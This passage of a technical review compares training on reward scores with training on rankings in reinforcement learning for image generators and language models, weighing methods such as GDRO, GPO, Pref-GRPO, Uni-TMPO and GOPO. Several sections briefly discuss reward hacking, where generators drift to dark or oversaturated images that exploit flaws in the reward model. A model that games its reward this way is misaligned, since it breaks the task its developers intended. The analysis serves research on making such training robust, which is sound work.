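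The quality comparison may be unfair to Flow-GRPO, because Wang and colleagues do not state whether their version included a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty makes a large difference to image quality. They trained a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and measured quality with a separate rating model. The generator's rating was 4.07 before this training. After training on text, it was 3.66 without the penalty and 4.06 with it, while the text score was almost the same (0.93 and 0.92). After training on GenEval, the rating was 2.77 without the penalty and 4.01 with it, and the task score was 0.95 in both cases. The penalty made training slower, so adding it would probably improve Flow-GRPO's pictures but increase GDRO's lead in speed.

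These results don't show whether training on scores works better than training on rankings, because GDRO and Flow-GRPO both use scores. The two methods differ in where the images come from, how they estimate an image's probability and how large the groups are.

### The failure of DPO and the size of the group

The DPO rows look more relevant, since DPO uses only the order of two images. Wang and colleagues ran it in their own framework as GDRO with groups of two and a τ of zero. On text, it scored 0.816 around the time it collapsed. On GenEval, its score kept rising while more of its images degraded, so the raw curve did not show the problem. They conclude that group-level reward is important for stability.

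Their study of group size suggests that the group matters here and the reward may not. With scores, a τ of 0.05 and a β of 12, they tried groups of two, four, six and eight on the text task. Training with groups of two was unstable and collapsed, much as DPO had. The three larger sizes were all stable and gave similar results, with six slightly ahead. Combined with the temperature study, which used groups of eight, this gives four cases:

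| | Groups of two | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, τ = 0.05 | collapsed | stable |
| Rankings only | collapsed (DPO) | good result |

Training failed with groups of two and worked with groups of eight, whether or not it used scores. The difference between 0.816 for DPO and 0.872 for GDRO therefore doesn't measure how much performance is lost by training without scores. The learning rates also differed. GDRO used 0.0003, while DPO used 0.0002 because a higher rate made it collapse quickly.

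The run with scored groups of two is also a weak test. If two renderings of "cape crusader" differ by three letters, their scores differ by 0.25, and at a τ of 0.05 the better one gets 99.3% of the target probability, compared with 100% under DPO. Scores at this temperature barely change the training signal for most pairs, so the run shows only that this small change doesn't make training on pairs work well. Training on pairs might still work at a higher temperature.

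Wang and colleagues suggest that any group larger than two is enough for stability, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that larger groups make the gradient less noisy by putting more images into each update. Another is that with pairs, the term that protects the best image in the group would often protect a bad one. If four of a prompt's 16 stored images have perfect text, a random pair contains at least one of them 45% of the time, while a random group of eight does 96% of the time.

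Training on pairs can work. In *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026), a method that uses scores reached 0.87 on text rendering with stored images in groups of two, compared with 0.78 for DPO. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also reports useful learning from groups of two. So the collapse seems to come from GDRO's loss or settings.

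### How far the model may move

The KL coefficient β also had a large effect, but in opposite directions on the two tasks. With τ at 0.05, a β of 6 raised the text score to about 0.85 within 100 steps, but the corrected score soon fell and the pictures had stripes across them. A β of 12 was stable and gave better results. On GenEval, a β of 6 worked better than 12, and training collapsed only at 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that GenEval benefits from a looser constraint because it requires larger changes to a picture, such as moving or replacing objects.

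These results help interpret the temperature study because the optimum depends on the product βτ. The text run that collapsed at β = 6 had a product of 0.3, and the stable run had 0.6. Halving τ to 0.025 with β at 12 also gives 0.3.

### Four temperatures

Wang and colleagues trained on the text task for about 400 steps at each of four temperatures, using groups of eight and a β of 12.

| τ | βτ | Result |
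|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Learned too little; raw and corrected scores below the others |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | Best result, with good raw and corrected scores |
| 0.025 | 0.3 | Unstable; both scores collapsed |
| 0 (rankings only) | 0 | Between the results for 0.05 and 0.025 |

At a temperature of zero, the loss is the Plackett-Luce loss for a whole ranking, which Rafailov and colleagues derived in the original DPO paper. The GDRO run adds the term that protects the best image.

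Wang and colleagues conclude that "the ranking itself can provide enough information" to distinguish good samples from bad ones, and that scores can bring further improvement. The first claim seems plausible, because a model trained on the order of stored images got better at writing text. Its corrected score held up too, so it didn't simply exploit the OCR program. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the comparisons and how much from imitating the best images.

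The second half rests on the difference between two curves. Wang and colleagues report one run per temperature on one task, and give no final figures. They chose β and the group size using a τ of 0.05, so the run on rankings alone used a β that suited a different temperature. A ranking sets no limit on the gaps between implicit rewards, so that run might have done better with a higher β or a lower learning rate, but they didn't try either.

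The experiment also leaves out the temperatures at which scores could matter most. For two images that differ by one letter out of 12, the better one's share of the target is 5.3 times the other's at a τ of 0.05 and 1.2 times at 0.5. At values in between, which were not tested, the target would reflect the number of wrong letters without ignoring most of the group. The weak result at 0.5 is little evidence about these values, because that run's optimum was also ten times closer to the reference policy, measured by gaps in log-probability. A β of 1.2 would have given it the same optimum as the best run.

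### Why 0.025 collapsed and zero did not

The order of the results is odd because the training signal should approach that of a ranking as τ falls. The run at 0.025 should therefore resemble the run at zero more than the run at 0.05 does, and if low temperatures cause collapse, the run at zero should be the worst. The collapse at 0.025 fits the β study, where the text run with the same βτ of 0.3 also collapsed, but the ranking run, with a βτ of zero, got a good result.

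The gradient does not easily explain the contradiction. When two images have different scores, the better one's target is slightly below 1 at a temperature of 0.025 and exactly 1 for a ranking, so training on a ranking always pushes the model harder toward the better image. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the contradiction, and both explanations below are conjectures.

Tied scores must be common, especially among perfect images, because OCR scores move in steps of one letter and can't exceed 1. If four of a prompt's 16 stored images are perfect, a random group of eight includes at least two of them 72% of the time. The table shows the target at the first stage of the loss for an invented group of eight renderings of "cape crusader", of which two are perfect and two have one wrong letter.

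| τ | Two perfect images | Two with one error | Two errors | Three errors | Six errors | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.025 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The targets change gradually as the temperature falls to 0.025, then jump in the run on rankings alone, because a strict ranking arbitrarily puts one of the two perfect images first. So when there are ties, the run on rankings alone isn't the limit of the low-temperature runs, and its result doesn't have to follow their trend.

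Ties can explain why the two runs differ, but the difference seems to be the opposite of what published evidence predicts. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made language models worse at translation and summarisation, while versions of DPO with an explicit probability of a tie avoided the damage. This suggests that the arbitrary order should have hurt the run at zero. Equal targets may do some harm of their own in an image model, since training can make two tied images equal by worsening the model's predictions for the one it predicts better. Nobody seems to have tested this.

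The other explanation, chance, seems more likely. A run close to collapse may depend on chance much more than a stable one does, because a few bad updates can decide whether it recovers. Repeated runs of a stable recipe differ very little. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three random seeds per method, and the final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01, while the two methods differed by 0.34. GDRO on text, however, does seem to be close to collapse, since halving β or τ was enough to cause it. If half of all runs at 0.025 and half of all runs at zero collapsed, the published pattern of a collapse at 0.025 and none at zero would still appear a quarter of the time. The run at zero might also have collapsed after step 400.

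If chance can decide whether a run collapses, it could also account for some of the difference in results between temperatures of 0.05 and zero, on which the case for scores depends. Ties could explain some of it too. People who rank images could declare two of them equally good, so information about ties doesn't require scores. Only the run at 0.05 had this information, so its better result might have nothing to do with the size of the gaps between scores. A run at a τ of 0.001 would help to separate the effect of ties from that of gap size, because at that temperature the target still treats tied images equally but doesn't depend on the size of the gaps. Running several seeds at 0, 0.001, 0.025 and 0.05 would take about as much computing time as a few of the Flow-GRPO runs on GenEval.

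## Other comparisons of ranks and scores in image generation

GDRO uses scores to set a target, and stops pushing an image once its implicit reward reaches that target. Many other methods for image generators use scores only as weights, which determine how strongly an update pushes each image up or down. Evenly spaced ranks can also serve as weights, so researchers can replace scores with ranks without changing anything else. Two teams compared them this way using learned reward models and got opposite results.

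### Score gaps as weights

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) began *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* by testing whether DPO learns more from pairs with a large gap in reward score. They generated four images per prompt from different starting noise and scored them with ImageReward, a model fitted to human judgements. One DPO run used all six possible pairs for each prompt, another used only the pair with the largest gap, and a third used only the pair with the smallest. The largest-gap pairs gave the fastest training and the best final result, the smallest-gap pairs gave slow progress, and using all six came in between.

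In all three runs, the DPO update used only the order of two images, and the scores only determined which pairs it used. The largest gap in a group is always between the best image and the worst, so a developer with only rankings could have picked the same pairs. The experiment suggests that order is a better guide when the gap in scores is large, but it doesn't suggest that DPO needs scores.

The paper then extends the method from pairs to whole groups. If we add up the DPO loss over every pair in a ranked group of G images and drop the logistic function, image i gets a weight of G − 1 − 2i, counting from zero at the top. Four images get weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3. This simplified loss matches the original only at the first update, although the paper calls the two equivalent. DPO gives a pair less weight as the preferred image's implicit reward rises above the other's, while the simplified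 loss keeps its weights fixed.

Their own method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), replaces the rank weights with standardised scores, which are the same as GRPO's advantages. The loss is

Σ Aᵢ × (the model's error on image i − the reference policy's error on it)

where Aᵢ is the standardised score. The table shows what standardising does to two groups of four images. The first is an example from the paper, and the second is an invented group of near-identical images. The last column gives the rank weights on the same scale.

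| Scores | Minus the mean | Standardised | Rank weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 | +0.62, −0.18, −0.21, −0.23 | +1.73, −0.50, −0.59, −0.64 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 0.73, 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 | +0.015, +0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the first group, one image is good and the other three are about equally bad. Standardised scores push the good one up and push the other three down by similar amounts. Rank weights push the second-best image up, although it is hardly better than the worst.

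On the same data, GPO did substantially better than the version with rank weights, and better than DPO on the largest-gap pairs. GPO and the rank version differ only in their weights, so the comparison is fairly clean evidence for using scores. Its main weakness is that Chen and colleagues show the difference only as training curves, for one reward model and groups of four.

In another test, on a counting task, they replaced each standardised score with its sign rather than its rank, so every image above the group's mean got +1 and every image below it got −1. Across five random seeds, training began about as well as with the standardised scores but became increasingly unstable. They explain the instability with the example of a group of 32 images in which only one scores above the mean. The signs then add up to −30, and the pushes away from bad images dominate the update.

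Standardising fixes the imbalance. If one image scores 1 and the other 31 score 0, the winner gets +5.57 and each of the others gets −0.18, which add up to zero. Ranks that allow ties also balance, with 31 for the winner and −1 for each of the others. Whenever the scores in a group take only two values, standardised scores and tied ranks are proportional. So for a method that standardises, a checker that only marks images right or wrong provides no more information than a ranking with ties.

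GPO's weights don't provide a stopping point either, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely as the model's errors on below-average images grow. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.00001, the model quickly overfitted and collapsed, so Chen and colleagues had to reduce the rate to around 0.00000002. They also generated new images and updated the reference policy during training, which worked better than training on stored images.

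### How standardising magnifies small gaps

The second group in the table is the kind that Wang and colleagues worried about in *Pref-GRPO*. Its standard deviation is 0.011, so standardising multiplies every difference by 89, compared with only 2.8 in the first group. The best image in the first group is about 41 times as far above its group's mean as the best image in the second (0.62 against 0.015), but its advantage is only about 1.3 times as large (1.73 against 1.34).

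Small flaws in a reward model grow in the same way. Suppose the model scores every dark image 0.01 too high. This barely changes the advantages in the first group, but in the second it is as large as the gap between neighbouring images, so it can change which of them training favours. If this happens in many groups, the generator learns to make dark pictures.

This matches the drift that Wang and colleagues saw in their generators. Training on UnifiedReward produced the dark pictures, and training on HPSv2, another learned model of human preferences, produced the oversaturated ones. The quality of the oversaturated pictures collapsed at around step 160. HPSv2 also gave closer scores within each group, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish it, and HPSv2 may instead have been easier to exploit.

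### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO has a judge compare the images in pairs and uses each image's win rate in place of its score. It then standardises the win rates as GRPO does with scores.

Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents the magnification because win rates are spread widely between 0 and 1, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the judge's comparisons never contradict each other, the standardised win rates are the rank weights in the last column of the table, and the group of near-identical images gets the same advantages as before. The squares of standardised advantages add up to the number of images whether they come from scores or from win rates, so using win rates can't make the overall push on a group any smaller.

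Win rates can change how much each image influences training. In a group of eight, the size used in the experiments, an image whose score is far above the rest can get an advantage of up to 2.65, while win rates from a consistent judge limit it to 1.53. With win rates, an extreme score caused by a flaw in the reward model would give an image no extra influence. An inconsistent judge could also help. If it picks winners at random among near-identical images, its mistakes cancel out over many groups, whereas a small but consistent bias in the scores does not.

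The most useful experiment in the paper separates the effect of the judge from the effect of using only the order of the images. The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's scores in the first run, on win rates calculated from those scores in the second, and on the verdicts of UnifiedReward-Think, a separate judge built to compare pairs, in the third. Win rates calculated from scores contain only the order of the images and any ties, so the first two runs differ only in whether the update includes the relative size of the gaps between scores.

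| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| Scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench is the team's own test of how well images follow prompts. It has 600 prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the images. Training on rankings instead of scores added 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, or 88% of the total gain. The gain from rankings alone is small enough to be chance. All the measures in the table moved in the same direction, but they come from the same pair of trained models, so one lucky run could have raised them all.

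The evidence on reward hacking is stronger. Wang and colleagues report that training on win rates computed from the same scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, and they conclude that relative comparison is the "key stabilizing factor". This seems reasonable for how the pictures look, but the table doesn't support it for how well they follow prompts. Training on rankings even raised UnifiedReward's average score more than training directly on that score did, which suggests that instability held back the run on scores.

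Pairwise training was fairly robust to errors. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the judge's verdicts, the UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above that of the run trained on scores. The main disadvantage is that judging pairs takes longer than scoring images. With eight images, judging all 28 pairs took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for scoring. With 16 images, the times were 22 and 5 seconds.

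Adding scores to rankings could still help. The researchers combined the win rates with a score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. UniGenBench rose to 70.02 and GenEval to 71.26, but the aesthetic score fell from 6.52 to 6.44 and UnifiedReward's rating from 3.26 to 3.18. They saw no obvious reward hacking. However, CLIP added a new way of evaluating the pictures as well as new score gaps, so the gain may come from the different evaluation rather than the gaps.

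### Weighting the better and worse halves of a group

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method called DGPO, which puts standardised scores inside the DPO loss. For each prompt, it splits the images into those that score above the group's mean and the rest. Each half gets a total, which is the sum of its images' implicit rewards weighted by the size of their advantages. The loss is then

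−log σ(total of the better half − total of the worse half)

Standardised scores add up to zero, so the weights in the two halves have the same sum and the term containing Z cancels, as it does for pairs. For scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 1.04 and 0.72 in the better half and 0.24 and 1.53 in the worse half.

These weights preserve the relative spacing of the scores. DGPO pushes the image that scored 0.6 down only weakly, even though it belongs to the worse half, and pushes the image that scored 0.2 down strongly. A softmax at a temperature of 0.05 would push both down almost equally at first. But DGPO uses the gaps only to set the strength of each push. Its loss keeps falling as the difference between the two totals grows, so it has no finite optimum for a single group, just as DPO has none for a single pair.

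According to the paper, DGPO trains around 20 times faster than Flow-GRPO overall and nearly 30 times faster on GenEval. It raised the base model's GenEval result from 63% to 97%. The paper argues that GRPO succeeds because it uses detailed information about how the images in a group compare. That may be true, but the comparison with Flow-GRPO can't test it because both methods use the same standardised scores.

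The speed must therefore come from other differences. Flow-GRPO adds noise during generation, which lowers image quality when there are few steps, and it trains on the whole series of steps that produced an image. DGPO generates images without this noise and trains on individual noise levels. A version of DGPO that used evenly spaced ranks as weights would have the same advantages.

### A softmax over standardised scores

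*Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to using scores to set the target. Its method, Uni-TMPO, generates images in groups of 27, standardises their scores and applies a softmax to get the target distribution. A second softmax, over the log-probabilities of the random steps that produced each image, gives the model's distribution. As in GDRO, the method weights each image's update by the difference between its probabilities in the two distributions, but it does not divide the model's probabilities by those of a reference policy.

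Uni-TMPO standardises scores first, as Kaddour's method does, so it also magnifies small gaps between them. It skips a group only if the gap between the group's highest and lowest scores is below a small threshold.

The target can still spread probability over many good images. Suppose the checker only marks images right or wrong, and 9 of 27 are right. At τ = 0.5, each correct image gets about 10.8% of the target, and the 18 wrong ones together get less than 3%.

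Ma and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on three tasks and measured how varied its images were for the same prompt. The distance measure in the table is the average log distance between images in the generator's compressed representation. The feature measure uses a separate vision model and is more sensitive to content and layout. Higher values mean more variety.

| Task | Model | Task score | Distance | Feature diversity | Seconds per step |
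|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original | 0.647 | −0.031 | 0.211 | – |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.946 | −0.089 | 0.198 | 160.8 |
| GenEval | Uni-TMPO | 0.954 | 0.136 | 0.248 | 91.9 |
| Text | Original | 0.591 | −0.040 | 0.215 | – |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 0.944 | −0.089 | 0.211 | 121.5 |
| Text | Uni-TMPO | 0.951 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 76.3 |
| PickScore | Original | 22.604 | −0.056 | 0.214 | – |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 24.226 | −0.104 | 0.212 | 109.1 |
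| PickScore | Uni-TMPO | 24.301 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 68.3 |

Uni-TMPO and Flow-GRPO have similar task scores, but Uni-TMPO's images vary much more. On GenEval, the gap of 0.225 in the distance measure means that the typical distance between two images is about 25% greater for Uni-TMPO. Its images also varied more than the original model's, and they looked better by measures not used in training. On the text task, for example, Uni-TMPO scored 22.28 and Flow-GRPO 21.38 on PickScore, another learned model of human preferences.

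Flow-GRPO also standardises its scores, so this again compares two uses of scores. The result suggests that using scores to set a target distribution preserves variety better than using them as weights, perhaps because training stops pushing the model once it matches the target. Results from DGFS, an older method that also matches a distribution, support this, as its distance measure stayed between 0.108 and 0.155 on the three tasks. But Uni-TMPO also differs in how it generates images, which share their early steps and then branch at points that move later as training proceeds.

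An experiment with a simulated robot illustrates why it can help to know how much better one option is than another. The robot could take a short or a long route around a wall, and its reward was 90% for reaching the target and 10% for an efficient path. A ranking would have shown that the short route was better but not that the difference was slight. The robot took the short route in 95% of its successful attempts when trained with ordinary reward maximisation, and in 55% when trained with Uni-TMPO. When the researchers blocked the short route, only the robot trained with Uni-TMPO got past the wall.

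### A temperature test with no ranking at the end

*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the forerunner of Uni-TMPO and reports a small temperature study with two runs, each training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore for 500 steps. The main run lowered τ from 1.25 to 0.5 over the first 150 steps, and the other kept it at 1.

| Measure | Original model | τ fixed at 1 | τ falling to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
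| PickScore | 22.604 | 23.891 | 24.277 |
| HPS | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.373 |
| ImageReward | 1.119 | 1.501 | 1.610 |
| Distance | −0.056 | 0.199 | 0.204 |
| Feature diversity | 0.214 | 0.250 | 0.252 |

With the fixed temperature, the model's PickScore gain was 77% of its gain with the falling temperature. In the range tested, the lower final temperature, which makes the target sharper, also gave better results on the two preference models not used in training, and the images remained just as varied. Li and colleagues attribute the fixed temperature's weaker result to slower improvement under a flatter target. If that is right, a longer run might have caught up. The study also can't separate the effect of a lower temperature from the effect of changing it gradually.

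TMPO's update weights each image by log qᵢ − log pᵢ, where p is the model's own distribution over the group. Since log qᵢ equals rᵢ/τ minus a constant, lowering τ multiplies all the gaps in log qᵢ by the same factor. It never flattens the gaps between low-scoring images, so it doesn't move the method from scores towards ranks.

For scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a τ of 0.05 and a model that starts with equal shares, TMPO's weights are +1.3, −0.7, −6.7 and −14.7. A single softmax loss gives pushes of +0.63, −0.13, −0.25 and −0.25. TMPO's signal therefore never becomes a ranking, however low the temperature, so the study shows how strongly the scores should count but doesn't show whether the gaps between them matter.

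TMPO's temperatures are also hard to compare with GDRO's. TMPO divides the log-probability of an image by the number of dimensions in its compressed representation, which is in the tens of thousands. According to the paper, this factor cancels in the softmax, but dividing every input to a softmax by the same number changes the shares. The division acts like a very small β, so for a given τ, the model's actual probabilities have to change much more to match the target. A τ of 0.5 in TMPO therefore does not necessarily change the model less than a τ of 0.05 in GDRO.

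### Which comparisons favour scores and which favour order

Only two of these comparisons change the signal from score gaps to ranks and leave the rest of the method alone.

| Comparison | What reaches the update | What else differs | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO and its version with rank weights | Standardised gaps; full order | Nothing important | Scores |
| GRPO on scores and on win rates from those scores | Standardised gaps; full order | Nothing important | Order, slightly |
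| DPO on largest-gap pairs and on all pairs | Order of each pair in both | Choice and number of pairs | Neither |
| GRPO on scores and Pref-GRPO with its pairwise judge | Standardised gaps; win rates | Judge | Can't tell |
| DGPO and Flow-GRPO | Standardised gaps in both | Loss, image generation | Can't tell |
| Uni-TMPO and Flow-GRPO | Softmax of standardised gaps; standardised gaps | Loss, image generation | Can't tell |
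| GPO and published DPO models | Standardised gaps; order of human-labelled pairs | Images, labels, loss | Can't tell |

In the last row, GPO raised the ImageReward score of the generator Stable Diffusion XL from 0.80 to 1.29, while the published DPO version reached 0.99. But GPO trained the generator on its own new images, scored by a learned model, while the DPO version was trained on pairs of images that people had labelled. Either difference could explain GPO's higher score.

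The two clean comparisons may disagree because they used different kinds of image groups. Chen and colleagues started each image from different noise, so the images in a group could differ a great deal, as in the first group of the opening table. The eight images in a Pref-GRPO group started from the same noise and differed only through the noise added later. They were probably more alike, so error likely made up a larger part of the gaps between their scores. Replacing scores with evenly spaced ranks would therefore discard mostly error in the Pref-GRPO groups, but it would lose useful information in Chen and colleagues' groups.

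The two teams also used different reward models and measured different things, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, whether ranks or scores work better could change during a single run, because a generator can lose variety as it trains, making the images in each group more similar.

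## Ranks against scores in language models

GOPO, the variant of GRPO for language models, replaces standardised scores with evenly spaced ranks, much as in the two clean image comparisons. It has been tested more than either of them, and Choi and colleagues conclude that ranks train a model better and faster. But GOPO's advantage values are also larger than GRPO's, so some of the benefit may come from their size.

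### What GOPO changes

In a group of G responses, the response in place k gets an advantage of

2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1)

The table compares this with GRPO for an invented group of eight summaries, one of which scored very badly. The last row divides GOPO's advantages by 1.31, which gives them the same overall size as GRPO's.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
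| Score | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| GRPO | +0.67 | +0.59 | +0.45 | +0.37 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.07 | −2.60 |
| GOPO | +2.00 | +1.43 | +0.86 | +0.29 | −0.29 | −0.86 | −1.43 | −2.00 |
| GOPO, rescaled | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

GRPO mainly pushes the worst summary down and hardly distinguishes the other seven. GOPO separates all eight, and lowers three that GRPO raises. If the reward model wrongly gave a decent summary −2.0, the error has less effect under GOPO, but if the summary really is terrible, GOPO loses some of the useful signal because it pushes the seventh-ranked summary down almost as hard as the worst one.

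### Results on three tasks

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write summaries, continue chats and follow instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt scored by a learned reward model. GOPO's average reward stayed above GRPO's throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. GOPO also reached GRPO's final held-out reward in about half the steps, for example 100 instead of 200 with the 8B model on summaries.

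GPT-5 then compared responses from the two methods at the same training step. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won a majority of the criteria won the comparison. The averages below cover every reported checkpoint at three sampling temperatures.

| Model | Task | GOPO's average win rate | Range | Results below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
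| 1.7B | Summaries | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0 of 30 |
| 1.7B | Chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 8 of 30 |
| 4B | Summaries | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 5 of 30 |
| 4B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 4 of 30 |
| 8B | Summaries | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0 of 24 |
| 8B | Chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 5 of 24 |

GOPO usually won, but by a small margin, and the 1.7B chat result was close to a tie. The reported confidence intervals come from sampling responses repeatedly from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results of a second training run would differ.

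The win rates also leave it unclear whether GOPO produces a better model or just reaches the same quality sooner. On summaries with the 4B model, its win rate averaged 0.56 over the first four checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three, which may mean GRPO had caught up. On chat with the same model, it rose from 0.51 to 0.54. The evidence that GOPO trains faster is stronger. Choi and colleagues compared the earlier GOPO checkpoints, which had matched GRPO's final reward, with the final GRPO models, and GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time.

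IFEval is an instruction-following benchmark in which a program checks requirements such as avoiding commas. GOPO's best 1.7B checkpoints scored higher on it than GRPO's and came earlier in training. This is useful evidence because the scoring doesn't depend on a reward model or another language model.

### How much of the speed comes from larger steps

The paper gives a formula for the noise in the gradient. If the responses' contributions are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the expected squared noise is

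(σ²/G) × the average squared advantage

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its average squared advantage is always 1. GOPO's is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for a group of size G, which is about 1.71 for a group of eight. At that size, GOPO's root-mean-square advantage is about 1.31 times GRPO's.

Choi and colleagues point out that larger gradients make the model drift faster from the reference policy, and that this is consistent with faster convergence. But raising GRPO's learning rate also produces larger updates, so they aren't an advantage of ranks. Larger updates probably don't explain all of the faster convergence either. If GOPO were only GRPO with updates 31% larger, it would need about 76% as many training steps to reach the same point, but it needed about half as many.

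The KL penalty complicates this estimate. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels a uniform increase in the gradient, but larger advantages still gain weight relative to the penalty. Multiplying them by 1.31 therefore has the same effect as lowering β by 24%, which lets the model drift further and may raise the highest reward it can reach. The larger models also trained until GOPO's drift reached a fixed limit, and the judge compared both methods at the same step. If GOPO drifts faster, GRPO was further below that limit in each comparison.

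Choi and colleagues do not report two simple controls: training with the rescaled ranks in the last row of the first table, and plotting win rates against drift instead of training steps.

They also argue that ranks are safer in large groups, because the bound they prove on GOPO's gradient stays fixed as the group grows, while their bound on GRPO's gradient rises slowly. But the GRPO bound is looser than necessary. GRPO's squared advantages average 1, so their absolute values average at most 1, which gives its gradient a fixed bound too. With eight responses, GOPO's absolute advantages average 1.14. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer ranks in large groups.

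### A comparison with advantages of equal size

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of step size by standardising the rewards again after every transformation. They trained a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using scores from a critic that learns to tell GPT-5-Chat's responses from the student's. The table shows how another language model rated the 1.5B student's answers to held-out chat prompts.

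| Change to the scores before the final standardisation | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 46.40 |
| Keep only the best response's lead | 46.44 |
| Replace scores with ranks | 46.69 |
| Enlarge the bigger gaps | 47.36 |

The last method raises the absolute value of each standardised score to the power of 1.5 and keeps the score's sign. This preserves the order but exaggerates the largest differences, which is almost the opposite of how ranks treat the gaps. Ranks did slightly better than unchanged scores, and exaggerating the gaps did better than both.

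This is only weak evidence about GOPO. The test spaced ranks like a normal distribution, with wider gaps at the top and bottom, whereas GOPO spaces them evenly. Cui and colleagues had also trained the critic to produce scores with roughly that spacing, so converting its scores to ranks would have changed little. Without this calibration, exaggerating the gaps still raised the rating from 46.05 to 46.44 for the 1.5B student and from 48.44 to 48.88 for a 3B student, so at least some of those gaps were worth keeping.

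Cui and colleagues also measured how easily noise changes the order. In a run with the uncalibrated critic, noise of 5% reversed only about 3% of pairs but changed the top response in 13% of groups. GOPO amplifies small differences on the grounds that their order is reliable. These figures suggest that the order is reliable for most pairs, but less so for responses with the closest scores.

### Judges that can only compare

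Ranks are more clearly useful when the judge isn't good at producing scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better. Developers often turn this kind of judge's verdicts into scores by comparing each response with the same reference response and taking the probability that the judge prefers the response to the reference. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflects how much better or worse the response is.

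RRC instead counts each response's wins against the rest of its group, as Pref-GRPO does for images. This raised the result on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%, and on ArenaHardV2, a harder one, from 8.0% to 11.2%. GRPO standardises both signals, so larger advantages can't explain the gain. But counting wins takes several comparisons per response instead of one, so some of the gain may come from more thorough judging.

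Wang and colleagues argue that a good reward should preserve the order of responses and reflect how much better one is than another, and that win counts do both. The claim about win counts is doubtful, because RRC resolves contradictory verdicts into one consistent ranking, and win counts from consistent verdicts contain only the order. The experiment shows that ranks can beat poor scores, but it doesn't rule out that the size of the differences between responses matters.

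Other methods use relative judgements for similar reasons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a pairwise judge for tasks whose answers can't be checked. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) ranks responses by the size of the gradient they produce, a quantity with no natural scale. It spaces the ranks evenly from −1 to +1 to make them comparable across prompts.

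### Why pass-or-fail checks need ties

Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for tasks without a checker. When a checker only marks answers right or wrong, most answers in a group tie, and GOPO's formula has no rule for ties. The table shows a group with three right answers and five wrong ones.

| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.29 each | −0.77 each |
| GOPO, arbitrary order among ties | +2.00, +1.43, +0.86 | +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43, −2.00 |
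| GOPO, tied answers share their average | +1.43 each | −0.86 each |

If the order among tied answers is arbitrary, GOPO makes one wrong answer more likely. The problem is worse when all eight answers are right. GRPO then gets no learning signal from the group, but GOPO still assigns values from 2 to −2, so its update is pure noise. Such groups become more common as the model improves.

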